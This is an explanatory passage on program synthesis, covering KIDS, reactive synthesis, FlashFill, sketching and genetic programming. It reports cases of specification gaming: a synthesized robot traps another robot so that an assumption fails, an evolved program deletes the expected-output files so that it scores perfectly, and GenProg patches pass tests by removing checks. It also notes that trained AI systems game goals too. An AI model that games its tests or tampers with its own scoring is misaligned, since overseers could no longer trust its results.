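KIDS, the Kestrel Interactive Development System, left the strategic decisions to the user and automated most of the detail. It was active from 1987 to 2001, according to Kestrel Institute's *KIDS (Kestrel Interactive Development System) Project*. *KIDS* (Smith, 1990) describes how the system's designer, Douglas Smith, used it to derive a program that finds every solution to the eight queens puzzle, for boards of any size. He made 16 decisions, such as choosing a search method from a menu or pointing to an expression that the system should simplify. This took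 about 15 minutes. The system's initial program took about an hour to find all 92 solutions for eight queens, and the optimized one took less than a second.

Those 15 minutes do not include the time Smith spent on the domain theory, the definitions and laws that let the system reason about queens. His later paper, also titled *KIDS* (Smith, 1991), shows how long that can take. Its example is the Costas array, an arrangement of the numbers 1 to n that engineers use to design radar and sonar signals. No two pairs of neighbouring numbers may have the same difference, and the same rule applies separately to pairs two places apart, three places apart and so on. The arrangement 1, 2, 4, 3 qualifies, since neighbours differ by 1, 2 and −1 and numbers two places apart differ by 3 and 1, but 1, 3, 2, 4 does not, because neighbours differ by 2 twice.

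Smith first defined each row of differences separately, but the laws became so complicated that he had trouble developing them. He started again with the whole table of differences as the basic concept and got a simpler law. If two sequences are joined, the new table contains the two old tables and the differences between numbers from one sequence and numbers from the other. A search program can use this law to compute only the new differences when it adds a number to a partial solution. As with the two models of the magic square, both formulations describe the same arrays, but the second is much more useful to the machine.

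Although the Costas array problem can be stated in one sentence, the project took about a week of skilled work. Most of that went into the domain theory, and the derivation took less than a day. The initial program found all 760 Costas arrays of size 9 in just under 50 minutes, and the optimized one took about five minutes. When Smith chose the data structures by hand, the time fell to 12 seconds. He then translated the program into C, confirmed the published count for size 17, and extended the known counts to sizes 18, 19 and 20.

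KIDS preserves correctness only if the laws are true. In Smith's printed domain theory, the law for adding a number to the front of a sequence has the same formula as the law for adding it to the end. When 7 is added to the front of 1, 3, the formula gives the differences for 1, 3, 7 instead of those for 7, 1, 3. This may be a mistake in the listing, and it would not have affected the search program, which adds numbers only at the end. But a synthesizer that used the law could derive a wrong program by valid steps.

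Some of the work was reusable. KIDS had about 700 rules by 1990, many of them about sequences, sets and other things that programs have in common. But the laws about difference tables were of little use outside this problem. Smith expected that with better tools, "a greater proportion of the effort" would go into domain theories and specifications, and he thought the system would need a skilled user. He also acknowledged that for some software, such as programs that print reports, the specification may contain almost as much detail as the program, in which case a synthesizer saves little.

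### Programs that never finish

An arbiter is a circuit that decides which device may use a shared connection, or bus. Like an operating system, it has to keep responding to requests, so computer scientists call it a reactive system. Attempts to synthesize such systems go back at least to the logician Alonzo Church. *Reactive Synthesis*, a 2018 paper, repeats the old promise that coding and testing "are eliminated from the development process".

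People usually specify these systems in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. An arbiter for two devices might have these requirements:

- always, if a device requests the bus, it eventually gets it
- never do both devices have the bus at once

The synthesizer treats this as a game between the system and its environment. In each turn the environment chooses the inputs (the requests), and the system then chooses the outputs (who gets the bus). The system wins if the endless sequence of turns meets the specification. A strategy that wins against every possible environment is a correct program.

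The synthesizer finds such a strategy by working backwards. To check whether the system can obey a rule forever, it starts with all the states that obey the rule. It then repeatedly removes states from which the environment can force the game out of the set, until there are none left to remove. If the starting state is still in the set, the system can win by always choosing a move that stays inside. If something must happen repeatedly, the synthesizer also looks for states from which the system can force it to happen, and checks that the system can then force it again.

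Sometimes no strategy wins. Suppose the specification requires the arbiter to grant each request in the turn it is made. If both devices make a request at once, the arbiter must break one of its rules. The specification is consistent, since the arbiter could obey it as long as the requests never clashed, but it is called unrealizable because no program can guarantee to meet it. The synthesizer can show the user how the environment wins, in this case by making two requests at once.

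That explains the problem, but the user still has to choose a repair. The user could weaken the guarantee so that the arbiter only has to grant each request eventually. But if a device may keep the bus for ever and the arbiter can't take it back, the specification is still unrealizable, and the user has to add an environment assumption that devices always release the bus. The user could instead assume that the devices never make requests at the same time. The synthesizer can check whether an assumption makes the game winnable, but only someone who knows the devices can tell whether the assumption is true.

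Solving the game can also take far too long. In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that synthesis from full linear temporal logic can take doubly exponential time. A cost of 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 65,536 steps for n = 4 and over four billion for n = 5. Researchers therefore looked for a smaller language that people could still use. The most successful one is GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, in which the main part of a specification has this form:

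if p₁, …, pₘ each happen again and again, then q₁, …, qₙ each happen again and again

GR(1) also allows rules about the starting state and single steps. The time to solve a GR(1) game grows with the square of the number of states. This is a large improvement, but each yes-or-no signal doubles the number of states, so 20 signals give more than a million. The user must also fit the requirements into this form. For instance, "every request eventually succeeds" becomes "again and again, there is a moment when the device is not waiting".

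### The AMBA arbiter

The best-known test of GR(1) synthesis is the arbiter for AMBA AHB, a bus standard from the chip designer ARM. Roderick Bloem and his colleagues synthesized the arbiter in 2007 from eleven guarantees and a few assumptions. They found the specification shorter and easier to read than a handwritten circuit description. But the synthesized circuit was much larger than a handmade one, especially when many devices competed for the bus.

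Writing the specification was difficult because ARM's standard left many aspects of the arbiter undefined. Bloem and his colleagues had to decide what the arbiter should do in those cases, as anyone designing the circuit by hand would. A specification for synthesis has to cover everything that matters about the circuit and its environment, whereas one for verification can concentrate on a few important properties.

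The 2007 specification did not quite do this. *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* (Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2010) presented a more complete and more compact version. The 2013 version of *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from formal specification* explains that the original had lacked some important assumptions. Adding them led to smaller circuits and faster synthesis. A missing assumption does not make a synthesized circuit unsafe, but the circuit has to handle situations that never arise. A false assumption is more dangerous because the circuit may fail when its environment violates the assumption.

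Large arbiters remained difficult to synthesize. In *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study*, Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov (2014) avoided the growth in size by synthesizing a component that serves one device. Copies can then form a ring of any length and pass a token around it. This is a good solution, but it relied on people to think of using a ring.

### Winning by making the assumption false

A reactive system acts on its surroundings, so it may be able to make the specification's assumptions about them false. If the specification has the form "if assumption A holds, then goal G is achieved", a system that makes A false satisfies it without achieving G. An ordinary program can't make its own precondition false, because it receives its input before it starts.

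Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, gave an example with two robots in a small maze:

```
our goal      passage     their goal
their goal    passage     our goal
```

Our robot starts at the lower right and has to visit both of its goals again and again. The other robot starts at the lower left, and the specification assumes that it visits both of its own goals again and again. Each robot moves at most one cell per turn and can't enter an occupied cell. Walls separate the upper and lower cells at both ends, so the robots can change rows only in the middle. Without that assumption, our robot can't guarantee success, because the other robot could park in the passage and never leave.

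In one sensible strategy, our robot waits until the other robot has moved to the upper row, steps into the lower part of the passage, and waits again until the other robot reaches the upper right. Our robot then goes up and across to the upper left. Both robots return in the same way.

A standard GR(1) synthesizer called slugs instead produced a strategy in which our robot, if the other robot does not move immediately, enters the lower part of the passage and stays there forever. This traps the other robot in the lower left corner, with a wall above it and our robot beside it. The other robot never reaches the upper right, so the assumption is false and the specification as a whole is true, even though our robot never reaches the upper left. This is specification gaming, which means meeting a stated goal in a way its author did not intend. It also happens with trained AI systems, but here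 there was no training, and the synthesizer had solved the stated problem correctly.

Requiring both A and G would make the specification unrealizable, because our robot can't force the other one to move. A user who instead bans unwanted behaviors one at a time has to think of all of them. Banning our robot from staying in the passage, for example, would not be enough, because slugs also found a strategy that blocks one of the other robot's goals by sending ours to the lower left corner to stay there if the other robot moves to the upper row.

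Majumdar and colleagues instead changed the winning condition so that the system must always leave the environment some way of meeting its assumptions. They call such strategies non-conflicting. This requirement had to be built into the synthesizer because GR(1) formulas describe what happens in a single run and cannot express what could still happen. With this change, the synthesizer found the sensible strategy.

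The better strategies were larger and took longer to find. In the original maze, the blocking strategy had 10 states and the non-conflicting one had 46. In a version with 20 rows, the blocking strategy had 64 states and took 21 seconds to compute, while the non-conflicting one had 5,799 states and took 201 seconds. Blocking the other robot is much simpler than sharing the maze with it, so a search for small programs would tend to favour the wrong ones.

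Majumdar and colleagues compared their approach with several others. They differ in how far the system may rely on the environment, and therefore in what the specifier has to know about it:

| Approach | What the system must achieve | What the specifier has to add or accept |
|---|---|---|
| Non-conflicting strategies | G whenever A holds, while always leaving A possible | No new formulas, but an accurate model of what the environment is able to do |
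| Cooperative reactive synthesis | Both A and G if it can force them, and otherwise G with suitable help from the environment | A decision about how much help is realistic |
| Obliging games | G even if A fails, while always leaving A possible | A goal modest enough to achieve without relying on A |
| Assume-admissible synthesis | G against any environment that doesn't play plainly inferior strategies | A goal for the environment, and a reason to think that it will pursue the goal sensibly |
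| Assume-guarantee and rational synthesis | G against an environment whose strategy is known or can be imposed | Precise knowledge of the environment's strategy, or control over it |

The non-conflicting approach seems to require the least from the specifier, but the model it needs can be hard to get right. Suppose the other robot has to return to the lower left to recharge before it can reach the upper right. If the model leaves out the battery, our robot's strategy can block the other robot from its charger, because in the model the way to the upper right is still open.

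## Program synthesis from examples and partial programs

Smith spent a week on definitions and laws for Costas arrays, but few people would do that to tidy up a column of phone numbers. Researchers therefore looked for ways to let people state less. In programming by example, the user gives a few inputs with the outputs they want, and the machine looks for a program that produces them. In sketching, the user writes most of a program and leaves holes for the machine to fill.

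Sumit Gulwani, a researcher at Microsoft, studied Excel help forums and found that users mostly described the text-processing program they wanted by giving examples (*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, 2011). In one exchange, a user wanted to extract phone numbers from untidy records. An expert suggested taking the twelve characters after the first "]", which failed on a record with no bracket. The expert then suggested searching for the first hyphen, which failed on a record containing the name GEDA-MARY. Searching for the pattern ???-???-???? finally worked on every row. Such exchanges could take days. Gulwani built a synthesizer to replace the expert, and Microsoft released the technique as the FlashFill feature of Excel 2013.

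### One example, many programs

Suppose a user wants the middle part of some phone numbers and types 706 next to 425-706-7709. Gulwani lists the first five rules below as ways to get this result, and his system's language can express the other three as well:

| Rule | 425-706-7709 | 1-206-555-0143 | 312-555-0178 x12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second number | 706 | 206 | 555 |
| The first number with a hyphen on both sides | 706 | 206 | 555 |
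| The first number that follows a number and a hyphen | 706 | 206 | 555 |
| Everything between the first hyphen and the last | 706 | 206-555 | 555 |
| The second-last run of letters or digits | 706 | 555 | 0178 |
| Everything between the last two hyphens | 706 | 555 | 555 |
| Characters 5 to 7 | 706 | 6-5 | 555 |
| Always 706 | 706 | 706 | 706 |

The full set of matching programs is far too large to list, so the system stores descriptions of their parts. In the first row, the start of 706 can be described as just after the first hyphen, just after the second hyphen from the right, or at character 5. Its end can be described as just before the second hyphen, just before the last hyphen, or at character 7. Any of the three starts can go with any of the three ends, so six descriptions represent nine programs. With a hundred starts and a hundred ends, 200 descriptions would represent 10,000 programs.

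A program can also build its output from several pieces, some copied from the input and some constant. The system represents the choices as a graph, with a node at each position in the output and an arrow from every node to every later one. Each arrow is labeled with all the known ways of producing the text between its two nodes. Each route from the first node to the last is one way of dividing the output into pieces. An output of twelve characters can be divided in 2,048 ways, but the graph represents them all with 78 arrows.

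If the user now types 555 next to 1-206-555-0143, the system builds the same kind of set for this example and keeps the programs that appear in both. For the new example, a program could start the result at character 7, just after the second hyphen from the left, or just after the second hyphen from the right. It could end the result at character 9, just before the third hyphen, or just before the last hyphen. The only start that fits both examples is "just after the second hyphen from the right", and the only end is "just before the last hyphen", so one of the nine programs is left.

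The rule about runs of letters or digits also fits both examples, but it gives a different answer for the third phone number, which includes an extension. In such cases, Gulwani's system fills the cell using its preferred program and highlights the cell for the user to check.

If no single rule fits all the examples, the system divides them into groups and looks for a condition that separates the groups. Gulwani's colleague Ben Zorn wanted to add up the weekly visits to web pages in a directory called "pictures". He gave examples in which the output was the number of visits for those pages and 0 for the others. The system could not search for the word "pictures", but it got every row right because it found that only those addresses contained six slashes. The program would miscount in a later week if somebody had added an ordinary page in a deeper directory.

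Gulwani was pleasantly surprised by this result. He argued that the system only has to find a program that gives the right output for every row in the spreadsheet, even if it isn't the one the user has in mind. That argument is reasonable for a job that someone does once and checks, but weaker for a program that will run on new data.

### Deciding what the user meant

The system needs a ranking to choose among the programs that fit the examples. Gulwani wrote the first one by hand, on the principle that the simplest explanation is usually right. It ranked programs higher for having fewer pieces, for using patterns rather than fixed positions, and for copying text from the input rather than inserting constant text. He acknowledged that some of these choices were subjective.

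Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, showed why simple preferences were not enough to rank the programs that fit an example. One Excel user wanted to put "Mr." in front of some first names and gave the example "Roger" and "Mr. Roger". More than ten million programs fit. Some copy the "r" in "Mr." from the end of "Roger" and turn "Simon" into "Mn. Simon", so here the ranking should prefer a constant. But another user wanted "Mark Sipser" to become "M.Sipser", and if the "M" is a constant, "Louis Johnson" becomes "M.Johnson" instead of "L.Johnson".

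Singh and Gulwani therefore had the machine learn the ranking. They collected 175 tasks from help forums and the Excel team, used at most 40% of them for training and kept the rest for testing. Each task had five examples. They counted a program as correct if it fitted all five, and as incorrect if it fitted one example but not the rest. The ranking gives each program a score:

score = w₀ + w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ

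The g's are features of the program, such as the length of a copied piece, whether the text on either side of it is constant, and how common a pattern is. Training adjusts the weights, w, so that for as many examples as possible, at least one correct program scores higher than every incorrect one.

The learned ranking reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48. In one test on 123 tasks not used in training, it needed only one example for 91 of them, whereas the handwritten ranking always needed more than one. Singh and Gulwani say the learned ranking was pivotal in making FlashFill usable for millions of people.

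The system therefore predicts what the user meant from what earlier users wanted. Two people who give the same first example get the same program, even if they want different things, and at least one of them has to notice the mistake. In the test, a user who stopped after one example would have got the wrong program for the other 32 tasks. Some of these mistakes are easy to miss. Given an address in Cambridge, the system might learn to extract the third run of letters instead of the text between the commas. The column of cities would then read Cambridge, Los, Seattle, San.

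### Sketches and counterexamples

A sketch suits people who can program but would rather not work out every detail. The best-known early system was Sketch, which Armando Solar-Lezama and his colleagues developed in the 2000s. Suppose a warehouse packs items in boxes of twelve, and a programmer needs to calculate the number of boxes for n items. The programmer knows that the formula involves adding something and dividing, but isn't sure what to add:

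boxes(n) = (n + ??) div 12

Here "div" means division that drops the remainder. The programmer also specifies that the number of boxes, b, must satisfy 12(b − 1) < n ≤ 12b, so that everything fits and no box is empty. The machine fills the hole by counterexample-guided synthesis, a loop between a part that proposes candidates and a part that checks them:

1. The proposer tries 0. The checker looks for an input that breaks the specification and finds n = 1, for which the program returns no boxes instead of one.
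2. The proposer adds n = 1 to its list of test inputs. Only the numbers from 11 to 22 give the right answer for it, and the proposer tries 15. The checker finds n = 12, for which the program returns two boxes instead of one.
3. The proposer adds n = 12 to the list. The only number that works for both inputs is 11. The checker finds no input that breaks the specification, and the loop stops.

The proposer used only two inputs, but the result is correct for every n because the checker checked them all. Harder problems take more rounds. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) ran a tool of this kind on 42 problems about recursive functions, such as functions on lists and trees. It solved 41 and tried about 500 candidates for each on average.

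But the checker needs a specification, which the programmer still has to write correctly. If the programmer remembers that everything must fit but forgets to rule out empty boxes, the specification is just n ≤ 12b, and the checker accepts 15 in the second round. The warehouse would then send an unnecessary box with about a third of its orders. Without a specification, a person can act as the checker by looking for inputs on which the program goes wrong. FlashFill users do this, with no guarantee of finding such an input.

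In 2013 Rajeev Alur and his colleagues proposed syntax-guided synthesis, a common format for such problems that lets researchers compare solvers. The user states which kind of data the function works on, what it takes and returns, and what must be true of its results. The user can also supply a grammar, a set of rules for which expressions the program may contain. For the boxes, the grammar might allow n, whole numbers, addition and division. Like a sketch, a grammar makes the search smaller and lets the user exclude unwanted programs.

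Language models can now propose programs. Egolf and colleagues gave 148 of these problems to cvc5, a leading solver, and to GPT-5, a language model from 2025. cvc5 solved 137, and GPT-5 solved 143 with one attempt at each. On 433 reactive systems specified in temporal logic, the best specialized tool solved 396 and GPT-5 solved 229. In both cases a separate program checked the model's answers against a formal specification. For the reactive systems, Egolf and colleagues also used a setting that rejects any system that can get stuck, because such a system could satisfy the formulas trivially.

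Counterexamples also help language models. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports that models got substantially better at learning regular expressions (patterns for matching text) when a verifier showed them where their guesses failed. But a verifier can do this only if it has something to compare the guesses with.

### Do people notice the mistakes?

Soon after FlashFill came out, the Excel author John Walkenbach warned that it could "lead to lots of bad data", because most of the results would be fine and users might not notice the exceptions. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) quoted this warning and tested two ways of helping users. Participants extracted tables from three text files by highlighting examples. One version of the tool described its program in English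 and let users replace parts of it. Another compared the outputs of several high-ranking programs, found the first place where they differed, and asked the user which text to highlight there. A third, basic version offered neither kind of help. Each participant used a different version for each file.

The 29 people who finished had been told to make sure the results were correct. The researchers counted mistakes at 31 places that they had picked in advance as needing attention, without telling the participants about them. People made fewer mistakes with the questions than with the basic version (p = 0.01). The evidence that the readable programs helped was weaker (p = 0.06), and neither kind of help made people noticeably slower. Participants who made more mistakes tended to be only slightly less confident, so confidence was a poor guide to whether the table was right.

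Nearly all participants (93%) used the questions when they were available, but only 45% opened the description of the program. All but one had programming experience. Most of those who opened the description did not report trying the alternatives it offered. An expert user of a related Microsoft tool had already said of that tool's program display, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." Mayer and colleagues suggest that the readable programs may have reduced mistakes merely by making people look at the screen for longer. More than 50 other people gave up before the last task, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

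Supplying more examples can be hard for users. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) compared an ordinary synthesizer with one that also takes into account why a user would choose a particular example. Someone who wants to match any string of digits is unlikely to offer 777, so this example suggests a narrower pattern, such as one repeated digit. Participants using the ordinary synthesizer had to give examples of what the pattern should not match, which they found hard to think of. With the second synthesizer, they conveyed their meaning just as well without such examples.

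Users also have to decide when to stop giving examples. In the experiment described in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023), 11 students tried to convey 31 patterns each. They saw the synthesizer's best guess after every example and could move on after ten examples. Each task ended automatically when the guess was right, but users outside a laboratory have to judge for themselves whether it is right.

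*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) replaces requests for examples with multiple-choice questions. Suppose Alice wants to blur everyone's face but her own in her photos, and gives one edited photo as an example. If she is the only person smiling in it, the synthesized program might blur everyone who isn't smiling. The paper's tool, Socrates, looks for a situation in which many of the candidate programs behave differently, such as a photo in which Alice and a stranger are both smiling. It groups the candidates by the result they would produce, and Alice chooses the result she wants. Each option corresponds to a Hoare triple, with the situation as the precondition and the result as the postcondition. Her answer eliminates all the groups but one, so the tool tries to make the groups equally large. If the largest group contains 40% of the candidates, any answer eliminates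 at least 60%.

In a study with 18 computer science students, participants answered 88.5% of these multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to supply the output for a given input, as older tools require. For image editing, the figures were 88.2% and 57.9%. A wrong answer can still eliminate the program the user wants. If a task takes three questions and mistakes are independent, a user would get all three right about 69% of the time with multiple choice, compared with 26% when supplying outputs.

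Even a user who never makes a mistake can end up with the wrong program. Barnaby and colleagues also ran the tools on 157 tasks with a simulated user who always answered correctly. The older tools missed the intended program in roughly a quarter of the tasks on tables and other structured data, and in 15% of the tasks on images. Most of these failures happened because the tools stopped once the remaining programs agreed on a fixed set of inputs, even though those programs could still differ on others. The slash-counting program has the same weakness. Socrates found the right program every time, but the researchers had made sure it was among the candidates.

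People don't always prefer the faster tool. In *Programming by Example* (Santolucito, Goldman and colleagues, 2018), 27 IT professionals did three small jobs, such as moving image files to another folder, both by example and in the scripting language PowerShell. They were faster by example, significantly so on two of the three jobs, yet they rated PowerShell as more helpful. The researchers did not ask why, but one possible reason is that people find it hard to predict what a synthesizer can do. *Small-Step Live Programming by Example* (2021) describes a "user-synthesizer gap" of this kind among 13 programmers, even though its tool helped them solve harder problems faster.

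Examples can also contain mistakes. Santolucito and colleagues illustrate their tool with an example that turns the file name f.docx into a link, but the link's text is printed as "a" instead of "f". This is probably a misprint. Since the file name contains no "a", a synthesizer that used the example as printed would label every link "a". Gulwani's system can catch some mistakes like this. When a user typed "Kimberley" for someone whose name was spelled "Kimberly" in the input, the system flagged that the example didn't fit the rule for the others and suggested a correction.

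### Who does the work now?

Much of the work has shifted to the people who build the tools. For each kind of data, they design a language that can express most of what users want but is small enough to search quickly. FlashFill's original language, for instance, could rearrange a date but not work out the day of the week. Tool builders also encode preferences among programs, either by writing a ranking or by collecting tasks from which a machine learns one. They do this work once for all users, as the builders of Fortran's compiler did.

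But while a query optimizer's bad choices only slow the query, a synthesizer that ranks the wrong program first may give wrong answers, so users have to check them. Synthesis can still be worthwhile, since looking through a column is usually easier than writing the program that fills it. Highlighting the cells where the candidate programs give different answers makes checking easier still, as long as the right program is among them. If the language can't express what the user wants, all the candidates may give the same wrong answer, which the system then won't highlight.

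Some newer tools rely even more on the user's judgement. *ValiAssist* (2026) helps instructors review feedback that a language model has written on students' programs. When an instructor revises one comment, the tool infers a rule for revising others like it. The revision shows what to change but not which other cases need the change, and a language model decides whether each case qualifies. No formal check can settle whether those decisions are right, so the instructor has to look through the cases the rule would apply to.

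## Genetic programming: the goal as a fitness function

Genetic programming keeps programs that are only partly right and tries to improve them, whereas a synthesizer that works from examples normally discards any program that gets one of them wrong. The user writes a fitness function, which scores each candidate program, and the machine makes new programs by altering and combining the ones that score well. The method suits goals that are easier to measure than to define. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance it covers before it falls over.

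John Koza of Stanford University set out genetic programming in a 1992 book and became its best-known advocate. In *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, Koza and Poli describe it as a way to solve problems automatically from "a high-level statement of what needs to be done".

### One generation, step by step

Koza and Poli illustrate the method with the small task of finding a program whose output is x² + x + 1 for every x between −1 and 1. Each program is scored by its error, the area between its curve and the target curve, so zero is a perfect score. The programs can contain x, numbers from about −5 to 5, and the four arithmetic operations. The example uses a population of four programs, while a real run has thousands or millions.

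1. The machine writes four programs at random. In simplified form they are x + 1, x² + 1, 2 and x.
2. It scores them. The errors are 0.67, 1.00, 1.70 and 2.67. (Koza and Poli give 1.67 for the constant 2, but the exact area is about 1.70.)
3. It selects programs at random, favouring those with smaller errors. Here it selects x + 1 and copies it unchanged into the next generation.
4. It selects 2 for mutation, which replaces a random part of a program with a new random piece. The 2 becomes x ÷ x, which equals 1, and the error falls to 1.00.
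5. It selects x + 1 and x² + 1 for crossover, which swaps random parts of two programs. The machine had written them as (x + 1) − 0 and x·x + 1. It exchanges the "x + 1" in one for an "x" in the other, which gives x − 0 and (x + 1)·x + 1.

The last of these programs equals x² + x + 1, so its error is zero and the run stops.

Koza and Poli point out that a run hardly ever succeeds after one generation. This one needed only moderate luck, since by a hand count, 7 of the 25 ways of choosing one part from each parent produce the target. The odds are far worse for longer programs, so practical runs need large populations and many generations.

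The search also depends on partial credit. The program x + 1 produces a straight line and can't be right, but it has the smallest error of the four, so the machine is likely to keep it and use its parts. If the fitness function gave one point to a perfect program and none to any other, all four programs would tie and selection would be random.

### What the user has to supply

Before a run, the user carries out what Koza and Poli call five preparatory steps:

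| Step | In the example | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the inputs and constants | x, and numbers from −5 to 5 | Help with the search |
| Choose the functions | Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division | Help with the search |
| Write the fitness function | The area between the two curves | The goal |
| Set the parameters of the run | Four programs, with one copy, one mutation and one crossover | Control |
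| Decide when to stop | When a program's error is below 0.01 | Part of the goal, since it settles how close is close enough |

Only the fitness function and the stopping rule state what the user wants. The user also helps the machine, less visibly, by choosing the ingredients, which requires some idea of what the answer will look like. Without multiplication and division, the machine in the example could build only straight lines, so it would never find the target. With dozens of unnecessary functions, it would waste most of its time. Koza and Poli consider this choice usually straightforward, which is fair for arithmetic, but for a robot that mops a floor, the user has to supply functions for moving, turning and swishing the mop. A later system, the Genetic Programming Problem Solver, removed the first two steps by using one general set of ingredients for every problem.

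The example is also unusual because the fitness function contains the answer. A user who can compute the area between a candidate and x² + x + 1 already has the program. In practice the user scores each candidate on a set of measurements. If there are too few measurements, a wrong program can get a perfect score. Suppose the user knows the correct output only for −1, 0 and 1. The program x³ + x² + 1 is right for all three, but for 0.5 it returns 1.375 instead of 1.75.

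Koza and Poli list 36 results that they call human-competitive, including several quantum algorithms. To qualify, a result had to meet an outside standard, such as matching a patented invention. The list is good evidence that genetic programming can solve hard problems when the fitness function is right, but it doesn't show how much work went into getting that function right.

### High scores for the wrong thing

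Researchers who evolve programs have long told each other stories about scores that went wrong. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected some of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, with the submitters as co-authors.

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some of the creatures that evolved were tall towers that stood still. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that being tall would not help. The scores of some creatures rose almost tenfold. These creatures had a heavy head on top of a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into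 the air. The new score ruled out towers that stood still, but creatures could still raise it without jumping.

In another, William Punch worked with physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The fitness function was the physicists' existing, well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Their model had presumably worked well on arrangements a physicist would think of trying, but the search went beyond those.

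The sorting case came from GenProg, a system that uses genetic programming to repair faulty programs. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a buggy sorting program and scored each repair by whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output stored in text files. One program deleted those files, and every program then received a perfect score.

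These stories don't show how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and published what they called the "greatest hits". They believe that a gap between the score researchers intended and the one they actually used is probably the most common reason evolved programs surprise them. They also report that the GenProg researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or banning certain behaviour. Each exploit was in effect a counterexample to the fitness function, and a person had to recognize it as one.

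### Fifty-five repaired bugs

GenProg is also the best-measured case. In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tested it on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs totalling 5.1 million lines of code (*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*). They found the bugs by searching each program's history for tests that one version failed and a later version passed.

GenProg evolves patches, which are short lists of edits to the faulty program. An edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the same program, or replaces one statement with another. GenProg concentrates on statements that run during the failing tests, and gives ten times as much weight to those that don't also run during passing tests. A patch's fitness depends on how many tests the patched program passes, and the tests that originally failed count double. The search ends when a patched program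 passes every test.

GenProg found patches for 55 of the 105 bugs. Renting the computers for all the attempts cost $403, or $7.32 for each bug repaired. The work won a bronze award for human-competitive results, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award 2012 Humies Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair*.

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues examined GenProg's patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They first checked whether each patch was plausible, meaning that the repaired program gave the correct output for every input in the tests. GenProg was supposed to accept only plausible patches, but just 110 of its 414 patches met this standard, and they covered 18 of the 55 bugs.

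Most of the others had passed because the tests measured something weaker than correct output. Of the 78 tests for libtiff, which processes images, 73 checked only that the program reported finishing without an error, not that the image was correct. Another test subject was the software for the programming language PHP, and the script that ran its tests was itself written in PHP. GenProg ran this script on the patched version, so the program under test could interfere with its own scoring, as with the deleted files. If a patch made the script crash, GenProg could count the test as passed, because it ignored the part of the result that recorded the crash.

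Qi and colleagues then checked whether the plausible patches were correct:

| System | Bugs reported as repaired | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair, which uses random search | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE, which works without random choices | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali, which can only remove functions | Not applicable | 27 | 3 |

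Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting a piece of the program or making it exit early. Qi and colleagues built Kali to see how well a system could do using only such changes, and it did at least as well as the three other systems.

Deleting code scores well when the tests exercise a feature only once. Suppose a program has a check that rejects dangerously large numbers but also some safe ones. If one test fails because the check rejects a safe number, and no test supplies a dangerous number, removing the whole check makes every test pass. This happened with libtiff, where the patches reintroduced a vulnerability that allowed a remote attacker to run code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs, such as decompressing files.

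Such tests had worked well enough for the programmers, because a programmer knows what the check is for and does not want to remove it, whereas a search procedure is guided only by the score. Qi and colleagues also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program did, so there was nothing to repair. In those cases, the later test showed that the developers had changed their minds but gave little indication of what they now wanted.

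### Would better tests have helped?

An obvious remedy is to improve the tests. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty ones, added new tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all plausible but wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches.

So the better tests stopped GenProg from returning wrong answers but didn't help it find right ones. Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GenProg could build patches only from statements already in the program, and a correct patch for most of the bugs may need something else. Another research system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could express only three of them. The second is that the score gave the search very little guidance. Most of the bugs had a single failing test, so a patch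 either passed one more test than the original program or it did not. In Koza and Poli's example, x + 1 got credit for being close, but a nearly correct patch usually gets none, and a genetic search without partial credit is not much better than guessing. RSRepair's designers had reported that random search found patches faster than GenProg.

A fitness function must therefore accept only what the user wants, as a logical specification must, and also rank failures so that the search makes progress. These requirements can conflict. If Krcah had scored only true jumps, early creatures that could barely move might all have scored zero. Measuring height gave them partial credit, but it also gave high scores to towers.

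More information about what people want can also help. Prophet learned from a large collection of patches written by programmers how to rank its candidates, and it found correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs, compared with GenProg's two. FlashFill's learned ranking had helped in much the same way. Some of Prophet's advantage may have come from a wider choice of edits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking.

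Later studies found the same weakness in other languages and tools. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), 11 of 84 patches were correct. A patch could be wrong because it fit the test data too closely. For example, if the failing test used a 2 × 2 matrix, the patch might work only for matrices of that size. *E-APR* (2020) cites a review of more than 67,000 patches that found about 900 correct ones, for just 20 bugs.

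### Judging patches by other tests
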